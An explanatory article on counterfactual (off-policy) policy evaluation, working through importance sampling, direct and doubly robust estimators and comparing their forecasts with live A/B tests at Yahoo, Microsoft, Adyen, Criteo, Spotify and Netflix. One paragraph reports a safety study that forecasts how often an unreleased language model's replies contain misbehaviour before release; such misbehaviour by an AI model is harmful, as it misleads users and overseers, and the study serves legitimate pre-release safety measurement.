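# How well counterfactual policy estimates predicted real outcomes in deployed systems

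## What is a counterfactual policy estimate, and how is one checked?

A counterfactual policy estimate is a calculation of how well one decision rule would have performed during a period when a different rule was in use. The rule might choose which article a news site shows each visitor, which advertisement appears beside a search result, which dose a patient receives or which exercise a pupil sees next. Organisations make these estimates to predict how a rule will perform before they use it. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list advertising, medical treatment and personalised curricula as areas where using a bad rule can be costly or dangerous.

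A new rule is hard to evaluate from logs because they only record what happened under the old one. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem for stories on the Yahoo! front page. For each visit, the log held some information about the visitor, the story shown and whether the visitor clicked. If a new rule would have picked a different story, the log doesn't show whether that visitor would have clicked on it. Hospital records have the same gap, since they show how a patient fared on the treatment they received but not how the same patient would have fared on another.

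A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The logging policy is the one that was running when the data was collected, and the target policy is the new one under consideration. A policy's value is the average outcome if it made all the decisions, such as clicks per visit for a news site. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy from data collected under a logging policy. The propensity of a logged action is the probability that the logging policy would choose it, and overlap is the extent to which the logging policy sometimes took the actions the target policy would take.

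No method can work without overlap. Suppose a site never shows politics to a tenth of its visitors, and the target policy would show them only politics. Those visitors might click every time or never, so the value of the target policy is uncertain by up to ten percentage points, however many visits the log holds. The lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) show more generally that when two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of situations, a bias of about that order is unavoidable.

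Even a perfect counterfactual estimate describes how a system would have performed in the past. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They distinguish between how the system will perform after a change, which engineers want to know, and how it would have performed had the change been in place at the time, which engineers can estimate from logs. As Agarwal and Kakade note, the estimate is a good forecast only if the visitors and their responses stay much the same. It also leaves out the reactions of advertisers, who will change their bids when they see prices move. Bottou and colleagues explicitly set such reactions aside when they frame their questions.

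### Four ways to estimate

In an invented example, a site has two articles and logs 1,000 visits. Its logging policy shows article A with probability 0.8 and article B with probability 0.2. The target policy would show B with probability 0.9.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 40 | 16 |
| Propensity | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
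| Importance weight | 0.125 | 4.5 |

The old policy earned 56 clicks in 1,000 visits, or 5.6%. What would the target policy have earned?

Importance sampling, which many authors call inverse propensity scoring, reweights the log until it has the mix of actions the target policy would have produced. Each logged outcome r counts in proportion to its importance weight, the target policy's probability π of the logged action a in situation x, divided by the propensity μ:

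V(importance sampling) = (1/n) Σ r · π(a|x) / μ(a|x)

In the example, the target policy would have shown B about 900 times, but the log has only 200 visits with B, so each gets a weight of 4.5. Each visit with A gets a weight of 0.125. The estimate is (40 × 0.125 + 16 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 7.7%.

The method requires overlap, correct propensities and a log in which no unrecorded factor influenced the choice of action, but it doesn't require a theory of why people click. Under these conditions it is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Any single estimate can still be far off, because a few heavily weighted visits account for most of the total. One more click on B would raise the estimate by 0.45 percentage points, 36 times the effect of one more click on A. The standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 4.2% to 11.2%, a range that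 includes the old policy's 5.6%. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is about 246, meaning the 1,000 weighted visits give about as much precision as 246 unweighted ones. Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the weights multiply and the estimate becomes less stable.

The direct method takes another route. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and then averages the model's predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

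V(direct) = (1/n) Σ r̂(x, π), where r̂(x, π) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r̂(x, a)

Using the observed click rates as the model, 5% for A and 8% for B, gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 8%, which is again 7.7%. The two methods agree only because the example has one kind of visitor and the articles appeared in exactly the planned proportions. Real situations differ in thousands of ways, and the model has to predict click rates for combinations that the log barely covers. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that analysts usually fit the model without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions the new policy would seldom take. More data need not fix the model, because if clicks depend on age along a curve and the analyst fits a straight line, the line stays wrong at any sample size. However, the direct method doesn't divide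 by small probabilities, so its estimates vary much less.

The doubly robust method combines the two. It starts from the direct method's answer and corrects it with the model's weighted mistakes on the logged data:

V(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(x, π) + (π(a|x) / μ(a|x)) · (r − r̂(x, a)) ]

Suppose the fitted model wrongly gives both articles a click rate of 5%. The direct method then returns 5.0%. But B got 16 clicks in the log where the model predicted 10, and the formula adds the six extra clicks at a weight of 4.5 each, so the estimate becomes 5.0% + 2.7% = 7.7%. The formula also protects the estimate when the weights are wrong but the model is correct, because a correct model's errors average out to zero whatever the weights.

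When both parts are wrong, the protection is only partial, and Dudík and colleagues remark that neither is often exact in practice. If the site's engineers had also recorded B's propensity as 0.25, the doubly robust estimate would be about 7.2%, while importance sampling alone would give 6.3%. The remaining bias is the product of the two errors, averaged over the target policy's actions, so it is very small when both errors are small but not when both are large.

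The last of the four methods is to build a simulator, a model of the whole environment that includes how one situation leads to the next, and run the target policy in it. The estimate is the policy's average outcome over the simulated runs, or the same average calculated directly from the model. Thomas and Brunskill include a version that learns the simulator from the logs and uses no importance weights. A simulator can handle long chains of decisions. It also gives an estimate where the log has no overlap, which is convenient but dangerous because that estimate rests entirely on the builder's assumptions. Li and colleagues rejected simulators for news recommendation on the ground that they "unavoidably" contain modelling bias.

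Much of the difficulty goes away for anyone who knows every step between the change and the measurement, because, as Bottou and colleagues observe, they can rerun old inputs through the new system. Testing an image classifier on labelled photographs works this way, since the correct label does not depend on the classifier's answer. Deployment simulation, a recent method for language models, is close to this case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often the replies contain misbehavior. Because they measure only the reply, they don't need to guess how a user would have responded to it. The method still requires that the old conversations resemble future ones and that the test environment work like the real product.

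Confounding, the bias that arises when something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome, can make all estimates from logs wrong together. Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Doctors had given a less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better under either treatment. It succeeded in 83% of 350 patients, and open surgery in 78% of another 350, even though surgery had the higher success rate among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Weighting the two groups by their share of all 700 patients gives an estimated success rate of about 78% if everyone had the less invasive procedure and 83% if everyone had surgery. This correction is possible only because someone recorded the size of the stones. If the logging policy chooses at random with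 recorded probabilities, no such hidden influence can exist, which is why randomised logs matter so much to the accuracy of these estimates.

### Checking an estimate against a live result

The standard check is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. The difference in outcome between the two groups is the uplift. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) treats the estimate from logs as a substitute for this experiment. It contrasts the online test, which has data from both policies, with the offline test, which has data only from the production policy. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls A/B testing the gold standard for comparing decision systems. But Bottou and colleagues estimate that a typical test takes a couple of months after engineers have fully built the change, so companies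 would like to forecast first and test only the changes that look promising.

The researchers tested their method on Bing, where an advertisement had to clear a minimum score, the reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page view, collecting 22 million pages. They used importance sampling to estimate how many advertisements and clicks and how much revenue each page would have brought at other reserve levels. During the same weeks, a separate slice of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. Two conditions made accurate estimates easier. Most of the random multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74, so many logged pages had reserves near the tested level. The estimate and the test also covered the same weeks, so the estimate didn't depend on conditions staying stable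 over time. The intervals around the estimates widened sharply outside the range of reserves the researchers had explored.

A live check can test several things, and an estimate may pass on one and fail on another. The most demanding test is of the level, meaning whether the real outcome matched the forecast figure. Researchers often score this by the squared error averaged over repetitions, which equals the variance of the estimates plus the square of their bias. For rare events, it is more informative to use the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and realised rates divided by the smaller. If a harmful reply occurs 20 times in 100,000 conversations and the forecast was 2, the absolute error is only 0.018 percentage points, but the multiplicative error is 10.

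Often a decision depends only on the sign of the change, so forecasts can be checked by directional accuracy, the share of cases in which they gave the correct sign. When a team can test only one or two of many candidate policies, it needs the estimates only to rank the candidates. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on choosing treatment policies for healthcare, argues that for this, estimates need only correlate well with true performance. It uses two measures: rank correlation, which compares the estimated order of the candidates with the true order, and regret, the value lost by picking the candidate with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

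Estimates can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how well each will perform. Suppose three candidate policies have estimated click rates of 4%, 6% and 8%, and live tests find 2%, 3% and 4%. The ranking is correct and regret among the three is zero, but every estimate is twice the real rate. If the existing policy has a click rate of 5%, a site that relied on the estimates would replace it with the third candidate and lose a fifth of its clicks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related point that someone about to deploy a policy may need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger of deploying it.

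Many estimates come with an interval, and one way to check them is to see whether the live result fell inside it. The live result is also a sample, so it can fall outside the interval even when the method is sound. A 95% interval should contain the policy's true value 95 times in 100, but if the live measurement is as noisy as the estimate, the same interval will contain the measured figure only about 83 times in 100. A single near miss therefore shouldn't count as a failure. A single hit is also weak evidence, because an interval can be so wide that almost any result would fit. In the two-article example, live click rates of 5% and 10% would both fall inside the interval.

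### Why "no change" is the forecast to beat

An estimate can be close to the live result and still be no more useful than assuming that the new policy will perform as the old one did. That assumption is often a good forecast, because most changes to a working system have little effect. According to *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), industrial A/B tests typically involve small effects, many of them too small to distinguish from noise. If a new policy raises a click rate from 5.0% to 5.1%, a forecast of 5.3% is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but a forecast of no change would be off by 0.1.

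The reason is the same trade-off between bias and variance found in the estimation methods. A no-change forecast is wrong by the true uplift, plus a little noise in the old rate. An importance-sampling estimate doesn't have this bias, but it is noisier. With the logging policy and 1,000 visits from the example above, the no-change forecast would be more accurate on average whenever the true uplift was smaller than about 1.5 percentage points. More data lowers that threshold, and a target policy further from the logging policy raises it.

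Before looking at how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved after release, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the same rates as the preceding model. In the final analysis, the forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour but no better on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Much published work on off-policy evaluation compares estimators only with each other, which doesn't show whether even the best one is more accurate than assuming nothing will change.

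### What counts as evidence

Judging how well an estimate predicted reality requires two published numbers, the estimate and the outcome later measured when people used the system under that policy. A policy with a high estimated value but no live result is untested, however refined the estimate. The most direct evidence is a live test of the same policy, as in the Bing experiment. This tests everything behind the estimate at once, including the propensities, the model of outcomes, the engineering and the assumption that conditions hold steady.

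Comparing an observational estimate with a randomised trial also provides evidence, though of a narrower kind. The best-known example is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of an American job-training programme, revisited in Imbens and Xu's *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024). The programme had assigned applicants at random, and the trial showed a gain in yearly earnings of about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Imbens and Xu conclude that, after four decades of better methods, observational estimates can sometimes reproduce a trial's result. Such comparisons are a demanding test for confounding and poor overlap. They are a weaker test of forecasting, because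 the trial and the surveys cover the same years, and because they measure the average effect of one treatment, whereas a policy may choose differently for each person.

Checks inside a simulator do not count as checks against real outcomes, although they fill much of the technical literature. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight artificial environments, including a racing game and a car that has to climb a hill. Each policy's "true" value was its average over 10,000 simulated runs, so no person ever responded to any of the policies. The study is still useful for learning what weakens a method. All of the methods did worse with long chains of decisions, especially methods that depend on importance weights, and none was consistently best.

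Simulators are most useful for producing failures on purpose. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates a debt-collection business with a million loans, in which hidden borrower traits can influence both the collector's choice of action and repayment. With that hidden influence switched on, several estimators agreed closely with one another, but all put the score of a policy of home visits about a fifth too low. Most of the 95% intervals examined missed the right answer. Estimates from a randomised part of the log avoided the error, but their intervals were about three times as wide. Agreement between methods is therefore no substitute for a live check. The size of the error is specific to the simulated business, whose settings were deliberately not fitted to any real loan portfolio.

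## Did estimates hold when a service chose among a few options at random?

Off-policy evaluation is easiest when a service chooses among a few options, randomises some of its choices with known probabilities, makes each decision separately and sees the outcome within minutes. Yahoo, Microsoft and the payments company Adyen have each compared estimates with live results in roughly this setting. At Yahoo and Microsoft the estimates tracked live click rates closely, and at Adyen the better estimators correlated well with A/B tests. But none of the three published the estimated and live rates as plain figures, so the size of the errors is hard to judge.

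### Replaying the news at Yahoo

Yahoo's front page gave one story a prominent position, chosen from a pool of about 20 that editors refreshed every hour. For ten days in November 2009, the company showed randomly chosen stories to a slice of its visitors and logged about 40 million events. Li and colleagues used this log to evaluate other ways of choosing the story, with a method they call replay:

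1. Take the next visit in the log and give the candidate policy the information about the visitor, but not the story on display or whether the visitor clicked.
2. Let the policy pick a story from those available at the time.
3. If it picks the story that the visitor really saw, keep the visit, count any click and let the policy learn from the result.
4. If it picks a different story, discard the visit and leave the policy exactly as it was.
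5. At the end of the log, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

With K stories in the pool, the random story matches the policy's pick with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is or whether they would click. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of those the policy would have had on the live site. This is equivalent to importance sampling with a weight of K for each match and zero for every other visit. Step 4 makes the method suitable for policies that learn as they go, because they receive only feedback they would have had live. The drawback is that replay wastes data. With 20 stories, it keeps one visit in 20, or about 2 million of Yahoo's 40 million.

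Even an unbiased method can give a useless estimate for a learning policy in a single run. Li and colleagues describe a contrived policy that chooses between two articles based on the first visitor, then shows the chosen article forever. One article always gets a click and the other never does, so the average click rate is 50%, but every run returns either 0% or 100%. Estimates varied much less for three realistic learning algorithms. Across 100 runs of each on random halves of a day's log, the standard deviation of the estimates was at most 2.4% of their mean.

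For the live comparison, another group of visitors saw whichever story a production algorithm rated best, with ratings updated every five minutes. The researchers extracted the sequence of winning stories and replayed it on the random log from the same ten days. They describe the estimated and live click rates as "very close", both for individual stories and for each day. The error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of visits kept in the replay, as theory predicts. Visitors in the live group kept seeing the same winning story, which probably made them less likely to click, so the researchers counted consecutive views of one story as a single visit. The paper plots all rates after dividing them by a secret constant.

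A second comparison covered three policies that learned while they ran. One showed the most popular story overall, another showed the most popular story within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the last used a personalised model. The live click rates did not match the estimates directly, because business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page and the log did not record when. Li and colleagues reasoned that on any given day these rules would distort every policy's click rate by about the same factor, so they checked whether the policies' ratios of estimated to live click rate rose and fell together.

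Over 16 days in 2009, regressing one ratio on the other gave a slope of 1.019 for the two simpler policies, where 1 would be ideal. Over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113 for the simplest policy and the personalised one. Li and colleagues conclude that estimates from logs preserve the relative performance of policies, but the second slope leaves some doubt. If it reflects an 11% discrepancy between the two policies, that is larger than many differences a site would want to detect. In the paper's offline runs, for example, a personalised algorithm beat a similar unpersonalised one by only 4.4%.

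### Spelling corrections at Microsoft

After moving to Microsoft, Lihong Li, the lead author of the Yahoo study, made a similar comparison with Chen and colleagues for the part of a search engine that corrects spelling (*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, 2014). Someone who types "CCN" may mean CNN or CCN, so the engine can look up several rewritten queries and merge the results. The policy decides which rewrites to use.

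The team always included the top-ranked rewrite and decided at random whether to include each of the others, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 that were higher for rewrites with better scores. It did this because choosing rewrites purely at random would have given users poor results. The test ran for a week in late 2013 on a small fraction of users and produced about 15 million page views.

The team also tested whether the recorded propensities were right. If the log records a 30% chance for an option on a large set of pages, the option should appear on about 30% of them. Such tests had exposed errors in earlier rounds of data collection. These errors matter most for small propensities, where even a slight error can badly distort the estimate.

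During the same week, a different policy for choosing rewrites served other users. Li, Chen and colleagues estimated its results from the randomised log and compared them with the live results. The estimated and live click rates were close on each of the seven days, and the gap was not statistically significant. Estimates of where on the page people clicked, and how soon, were also accurate. The team also tried the common shortcut of averaging outcomes on pages where the two policies agreed, without using the recorded probabilities to weight them. This gave much larger errors from the same data, because the log contained too many of the choices that the randomisation made more likely.

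Like Yahoo, Microsoft published the comparison only as plots of rescaled values. The paper doesn't report how far the tested policy's results differed from those of the speller already in use, so readers can't tell whether the estimates beat a forecast of no change. The team later picked a new model with the help of its estimates, and a two-week A/B test found a statistically significant improvement over the existing speller. This is one correct forecast of direction, but the paper gives neither the predicted nor the measured gain.

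Prediction is much harder with many options and no deliberate randomisation, as another Microsoft study shows. In *Toward Predicting the Outcome of an A/B Experiment for Search Relevance*, Li, Kim and Zitouni (2015) tried to predict the results of experiments on search ranking, where each action is a whole page of results. The engine's rankings had changed often over six months, so they could use the different pages that the same query had produced at different times. Still, few pages matched exactly, and the method worked best when they treated two pages as identical if the top three results agreed. They tested it on 190 ranking algorithms from 44 experiments in the following months.

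For each new ranking algorithm, the method predicted a significant win over the old one, a significant loss or a tie. It was right 58.5% of the time. The researchers compare this with 33.3% for random guessing, but predicting a tie every time would have been slightly more accurate, because about 60% of the real outcomes were ties. They reply that such a forecast is useless, which is fair if the aim is to weed out bad algorithms. The method's predictions of a loss were right two-thirds of the time, although only 19% of the comparisons ended in a loss. Its predictions of a win were right only 38% of the time.

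### Payment routing at Adyen

Adyen processes card payments for other companies and tries to raise the share that banks authorise. It can require the shopper to authenticate, change the format of the message to the bank, retry immediately or request updated card details, as van Rooijen (2020) explains in *Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits*. Vangara and Egg (2024) report in *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* that 2 to 15 actions remain for each payment after contract rules and risk checks, with a median of 4.

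*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared four estimators with a year of the company's completed A/B tests. For most payments, the production policy took the action that its model rated best, and the logs held no action probabilities. But Adyen sent a small share of payments to random exploration, where each action's probability is known from the design (one quarter if four actions are eligible). Egg capped large weights and found that most of the noise disappeared at around a million transactions.

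Importance sampling had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results in every week of the comparison. So did a self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of payments. The direct method correlated negatively with the live results, and the doubly robust method's correlation was around zero. Egg suspects that the model of authorisations was poor, which would explain why the direct method failed. It explains the doubly robust result less well, because correct weights should make up for a bad model. Capped weights or a mistake in the propensities or the code would weaken that correction, but the paper doesn't investigate these possibilities.

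Egg doesn't say how many A/B tests lie behind the "strong correlation", only that they were "numerous". Egg also reports that 58% of Adyen's tests were flat or inconclusive and that these wasted over 20 weeks a year. If tests lasted one to four weeks, like those of Vangara and Egg, and did not overlap, there would be between about 9 and 35 tests a year. With ten tests, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.34 to 0.95.

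A correlation does not show how large the errors were, even if it is reliable. Egg lists root mean square error, which would show this, among the measures but reports no value for it. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between tests. If banks readily approved the payments in some tests but not in others, the estimates could track those differences without showing which of two policies was better on the same payments.

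Egg recommends using the estimates to decide which variants deserve an A/B test, which *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) also describes as normal practice. The most important figure for this use is how often the estimates would reject a variant that would have won. Egg considers this worse than passing a bad variant, because the A/B test will catch a bad variant, but a rejected one never gets tested. Egg's paper doesn't give this rate, and a small number of tests could hardly provide it. If 58% were inconclusive, ten tests would yield about four clear results, some of them losses. Outsiders can't calculate the rate either, because the list of tests and their results is confidential to Adyen, Egg's employer.

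The projection of 9 to 54 million extra transactions over six months assumes that faster screening would bring winning variants into use up to 12 months earlier. No experiment compared development with and without the estimates. Vangara and Egg equate a 0.1% rise in authorised payments with about 9 million extra transactions a year, so the projection would require a rise of 0.2% to 1.2%, sustained for six months.

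### Newer comparisons

Studies from 2026 seldom report both a forecast and a live result. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from past A/B tests to evaluate whether adaptive policies are worth deploying, but leaves live tests of its recommended policies to future work.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, came closer at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where a policy chose among five push notifications. Sales took weeks to appear, so the policy learned from faster signals such as activity shortly after the message. In the offline analysis, no alternative signal led to a policy detectably better than the existing one. The team froze its analysis and ran a new live test with its chosen signal, sending 10% of the messages at random. The test found no overall business gain, which Lee and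 colleagues attribute to the messages performing about equally well among the users responsible for most sales. They report that the live data confirmed an offline warning that a one-day signal would have favoured messages with middling or poor results after 25 days, but they caution that the 25-day ranking was uncertain and treat the confirmation as qualitative.

The same paper also reports a rare comparison of estimated and live click rates, based on public data from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. The researchers used about 10,000 randomised impressions of around 80 products to estimate the click rate of an adaptive policy that the shop had also run live. The live rate was 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, was narrow but missed the live rate. The intervals from importance sampling and the doubly robust method included it, but they were about 0.8 percentage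 points wide, nearly twice the click rate. If the live rate also comes from 10,000 impressions, it rests on 42 clicks and could easily be off by 0.1 percentage points, which would make the direct method's miss weak evidence against it. With so few clicks, the comparison is uninformative even though the data were randomised.

### What the successes shared, and what the randomness cost

The Yahoo, Microsoft and Adyen comparisons all had known probabilities, quick outcomes, very large logs and usually 20 options or fewer. Like the Bing experiment, they did not test whether an estimate made one month would hold the next. At Yahoo and Microsoft, the estimate and the live result covered the same days, and Egg calculated Adyen's estimates after the tests had finished. Estimates may not hold over time, since Van Rooijen describes a streaming company whose gains from Adyen's system varied, mainly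 because of changes in the outside world.

Random choices also give some users a worse option than the service could have given them. Microsoft limited this harm by always including the top-ranked rewrite, but as a result its log can't be used to evaluate a policy that would drop that rewrite. When Adyen randomised 1% of payments, only 0.7% received an action other than the model's top-ranked one, because a random choice among a few actions often picks that one anyway. However, a low rate makes data slow to collect. At 1%, it takes 100 million payments to gather a million random ones.

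Vangara and Egg estimated part of the loss from uniform randomisation by testing a scheme that explores promising actions more often than poor ones. On payments where the policy departed from its top-ranked action, the scheme did 11% better than uniform randomisation. Overall, it raised authorisations by 0.1%, which they equate with 9 million payments a year. But because the share of successful payments in the logged outcomes rose from 87.4% to 93.5%, there were fewer failures to learn from, and a later model trained on this data performed 0.2% worse than one trained on data from uniform randomisation.

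## How well did offline estimates predict live tests of recommender systems?

The policies at Yahoo and Adyen picked one option at a time, but most recommender systems fill a page with a ranked list of products, playlists or films. Offline estimates have been less reliable for lists. Across 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo, forecasts from the best estimator had a correlation of only 0.49 with the measured uplift. At Spotify, the best estimator put 82% of pairs of recommenders in the right order but greatly overstated their gains. Many teams instead use simple accuracy scores, which agreed with nearly all live tests of Amazon's product search but misled engineers at Pinterest.

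### Why lists are hard

A page with five slots and 20 eligible products can show about 1.9 million rankings. Even a system that randomises its choices will show most of them rarely or never, so the log has little overlap with a new policy. The importance weights also become very large, because when a policy draws products one after another, the probability of a list is the probabilities at each slot multiplied together. If the target policy is ten times as likely as the logging policy to pick the logged product at each of five slots, the weight is 100,000, and one click on that page can outweigh everything else in the log.

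Capping the weights usually makes the estimate too low, because it gives less weight to results from the choices that the new policy makes more often than the old one. In the earlier example with two articles, the full weights gave an estimate of 7.7%. Capping the weight of 4.5 at 2 lowers this to 3.7%, below the old policy's 5.6%, so the new policy appears worse than the old one instead of better. The bias is small only if the new policy does badly on the choices it favours, which its designers try to avoid.

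*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, by Alexandre Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo, shows how severe this trade-off can be. Using data from one live test, the team looked for a cap that would let it detect an uplift of about 1%. The variance was low enough only with a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a low enough bias required a cap above 10²³. That guarantee covers the worst case, in which every capped list would have earned the maximum possible reward. Display advertisements typically get about one click per thousand views, so the real bias at a cap of 100 was probably far below the worst case, but it can't be determined from the guarantee.

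The doubly robust method doesn't solve the problem either. Clicks are so rare and unpredictable that even a good model of click rates can barely predict which views will lead to a click, so its weighted errors are almost as noisy as the weighted clicks.

### Criteo's 39 tests

Gilotte and colleagues tried to correct the bias that capping introduces. The simplest correction is self-normalisation, which Egg also used. With capped weights, it amounts to assuming that the lists that lost weight would have performed like the rest. In the two-article example, this raises the estimate from 3.7% to 7.4%, close to the uncapped figure. But the assumption can fail when customers differ, as the paper shows with an invented example:

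| | Registered customers | Unknown customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% | 90% |
| Average reward, old policy | 10 | 1 |
| Average reward, new policy | 12 | 1 |
| Share of weight left after capping | 70% | 100% |

The old policy is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the new one 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1. Capping removes 30% of the weight from the registered customers, so the capped estimate is 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.74. Since 97% of the total weight remains, the estimate is corrected by dividing by 0.97, which gives about 1.8. A company relying on this figure would keep the old policy and miss an 11% improvement. The correction fails because it spreads the missing weight over all customers, although all of it came from the registered ones. Correcting each group separately restores the registered customers' value of 12 and gives the right answer, 2.1.

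The team therefore tested two local corrections. One grouped page views by predicted reward and corrected each group separately. The other corrected each page view individually by drawing sample lists from the new policy to estimate how much of their weight the cap would remove. For each of the 39 A/B tests, the team used logs from users on the old policy to estimate the uplift in a click-based metric, then compared the estimate with the live result. All four estimators used a cap of 100. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations.

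| Estimator | Correlation with live uplift | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain capping | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Global correction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Correction by group | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Correction for each page view | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of predicted wins that were real. The false negative rate is the share of real improvements that the estimate would have rejected. Egg did not report this rate for Adyen. With plain capping, a team that tested only predicted winners would have discarded nearly two-thirds of its improvements. The correction for each page view reduced that share to about one in six.

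Even so, 44% of the best estimator's predicted wins were ties or losses in the live test, and a correlation of 0.49 means the forecasts accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in uplift. Like Egg, Gilotte and colleagues worry more about rejecting real improvements than about false positives. By that standard, the estimates are useful for choosing what to test but too unreliable to replace live testing.

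The advantage of the local corrections is also less certain than the table suggests, because the 80% intervals around the correlations are wide and overlap (0.49 ± 0.13 for the best estimator and 0.36 ± 0.22 for the next). The logs came from the control groups of the same A/B tests, so the paper did not test whether the forecasts would hold in a later period. It also doesn't report how large the errors in the predicted uplifts were.

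### Spotify's playlists

Spotify's engineers could try about 200 ideas a week offline but only about five in A/B tests, so they wanted to use offline estimates to choose the best ideas to test. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared estimates with live results for 12 recommenders that ran in the summer of 2018, each on about 1% of users. The outcome was whether someone who saw a playlist played at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds.

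The page could show about 200 playlists, plus others from the user's recent listening. Because so many rankings were possible, the team treated each playlist as a separate choice and assumed that a user's response to it did not depend on the other playlists on the page. The team tried capped estimates with and without normalisation, the global correction that Criteo tested. It also tried uncapped importance sampling on a small log of pages that Spotify had shuffled at random.

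Twelve recommenders form 66 pairs. Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement in the paper, is 1 if the estimates put every pair in the same order as the live test and about 0 if they do no better than chance. It translates directly into a number of correctly ordered pairs:

| Estimator | Cap | Logged data | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 100 | 1.34 million observations | 0.33 | 44 (67%) |
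| Uncapped, shuffled pages | none | 6,285 sessions | 0.39 | 46 (70%) |
| Capped | 1,000,000 | 1.34 million observations | 0.42 | 47 (71%) |
| Capped and normalised | 100,000 | 1.34 million observations | 0.64 | 54 (82%) |

The last estimator also identified the two best recommenders, though in reverse order. The low cap gave the worst result. Its top-ranked recommender came ninth in the live test, and its error bars were misleadingly narrow, so most differences between recommenders looked statistically significant. The shuffled pages had no bias from earlier recommendations, but there were too few of them for a reliable ranking.

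The estimates were much worse at predicting the size of the gains. For the recommender that did best live, the normalised estimate was 2.59 times the baseline's rate, but the live figure was 1.56 times. The estimates overstated the performance of all 11 new recommenders relative to the baseline, by factors from 1.08 to 1.80. For nine of the 11, assuming no change from the baseline would have been more accurate. The overstatement may be partly because the estimate for the baseline was too low, but that would inflate every ratio equally, so it can't explain why the factors varied.

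Gruson and colleagues argue that a bias is acceptable if it doesn't change the order of the candidates. That is reasonable for deciding what to test, but the tau of 0.64 may be hard to repeat, because they compared the estimators and caps using live results they already had and didn't then check the best combination on new recommenders. They also acknowledge that 200 playlists is a small number for the field and that users' responses to neighbouring playlists probably affect each other. Jeunen (2019), in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*, calls Spotify's environment idealised and considers it unclear whether the method would work elsewhere.

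### Removing old items and adding new ones

In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure from Netflix, but for an easier question. They predicted how much viewing the service would lose if it removed a row of titles from its home pages. To do this, they estimated how much viewing a row adds on pages where it's eligible to appear, compared with what the system would show instead, and multiplied this by the probability that it's eligible. Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates had an R² of 0.82 with the measured loss of engagement, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.91.

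Removing a row is easier to evaluate than introducing a new ranking algorithm, because the log already contains the row and many of its likely replacements. There were also only eleven tests. If each counts as one data point, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. The team chose its estimator after trying several. The tests covered two families of rows, so part of the agreement may reflect a difference between the families.

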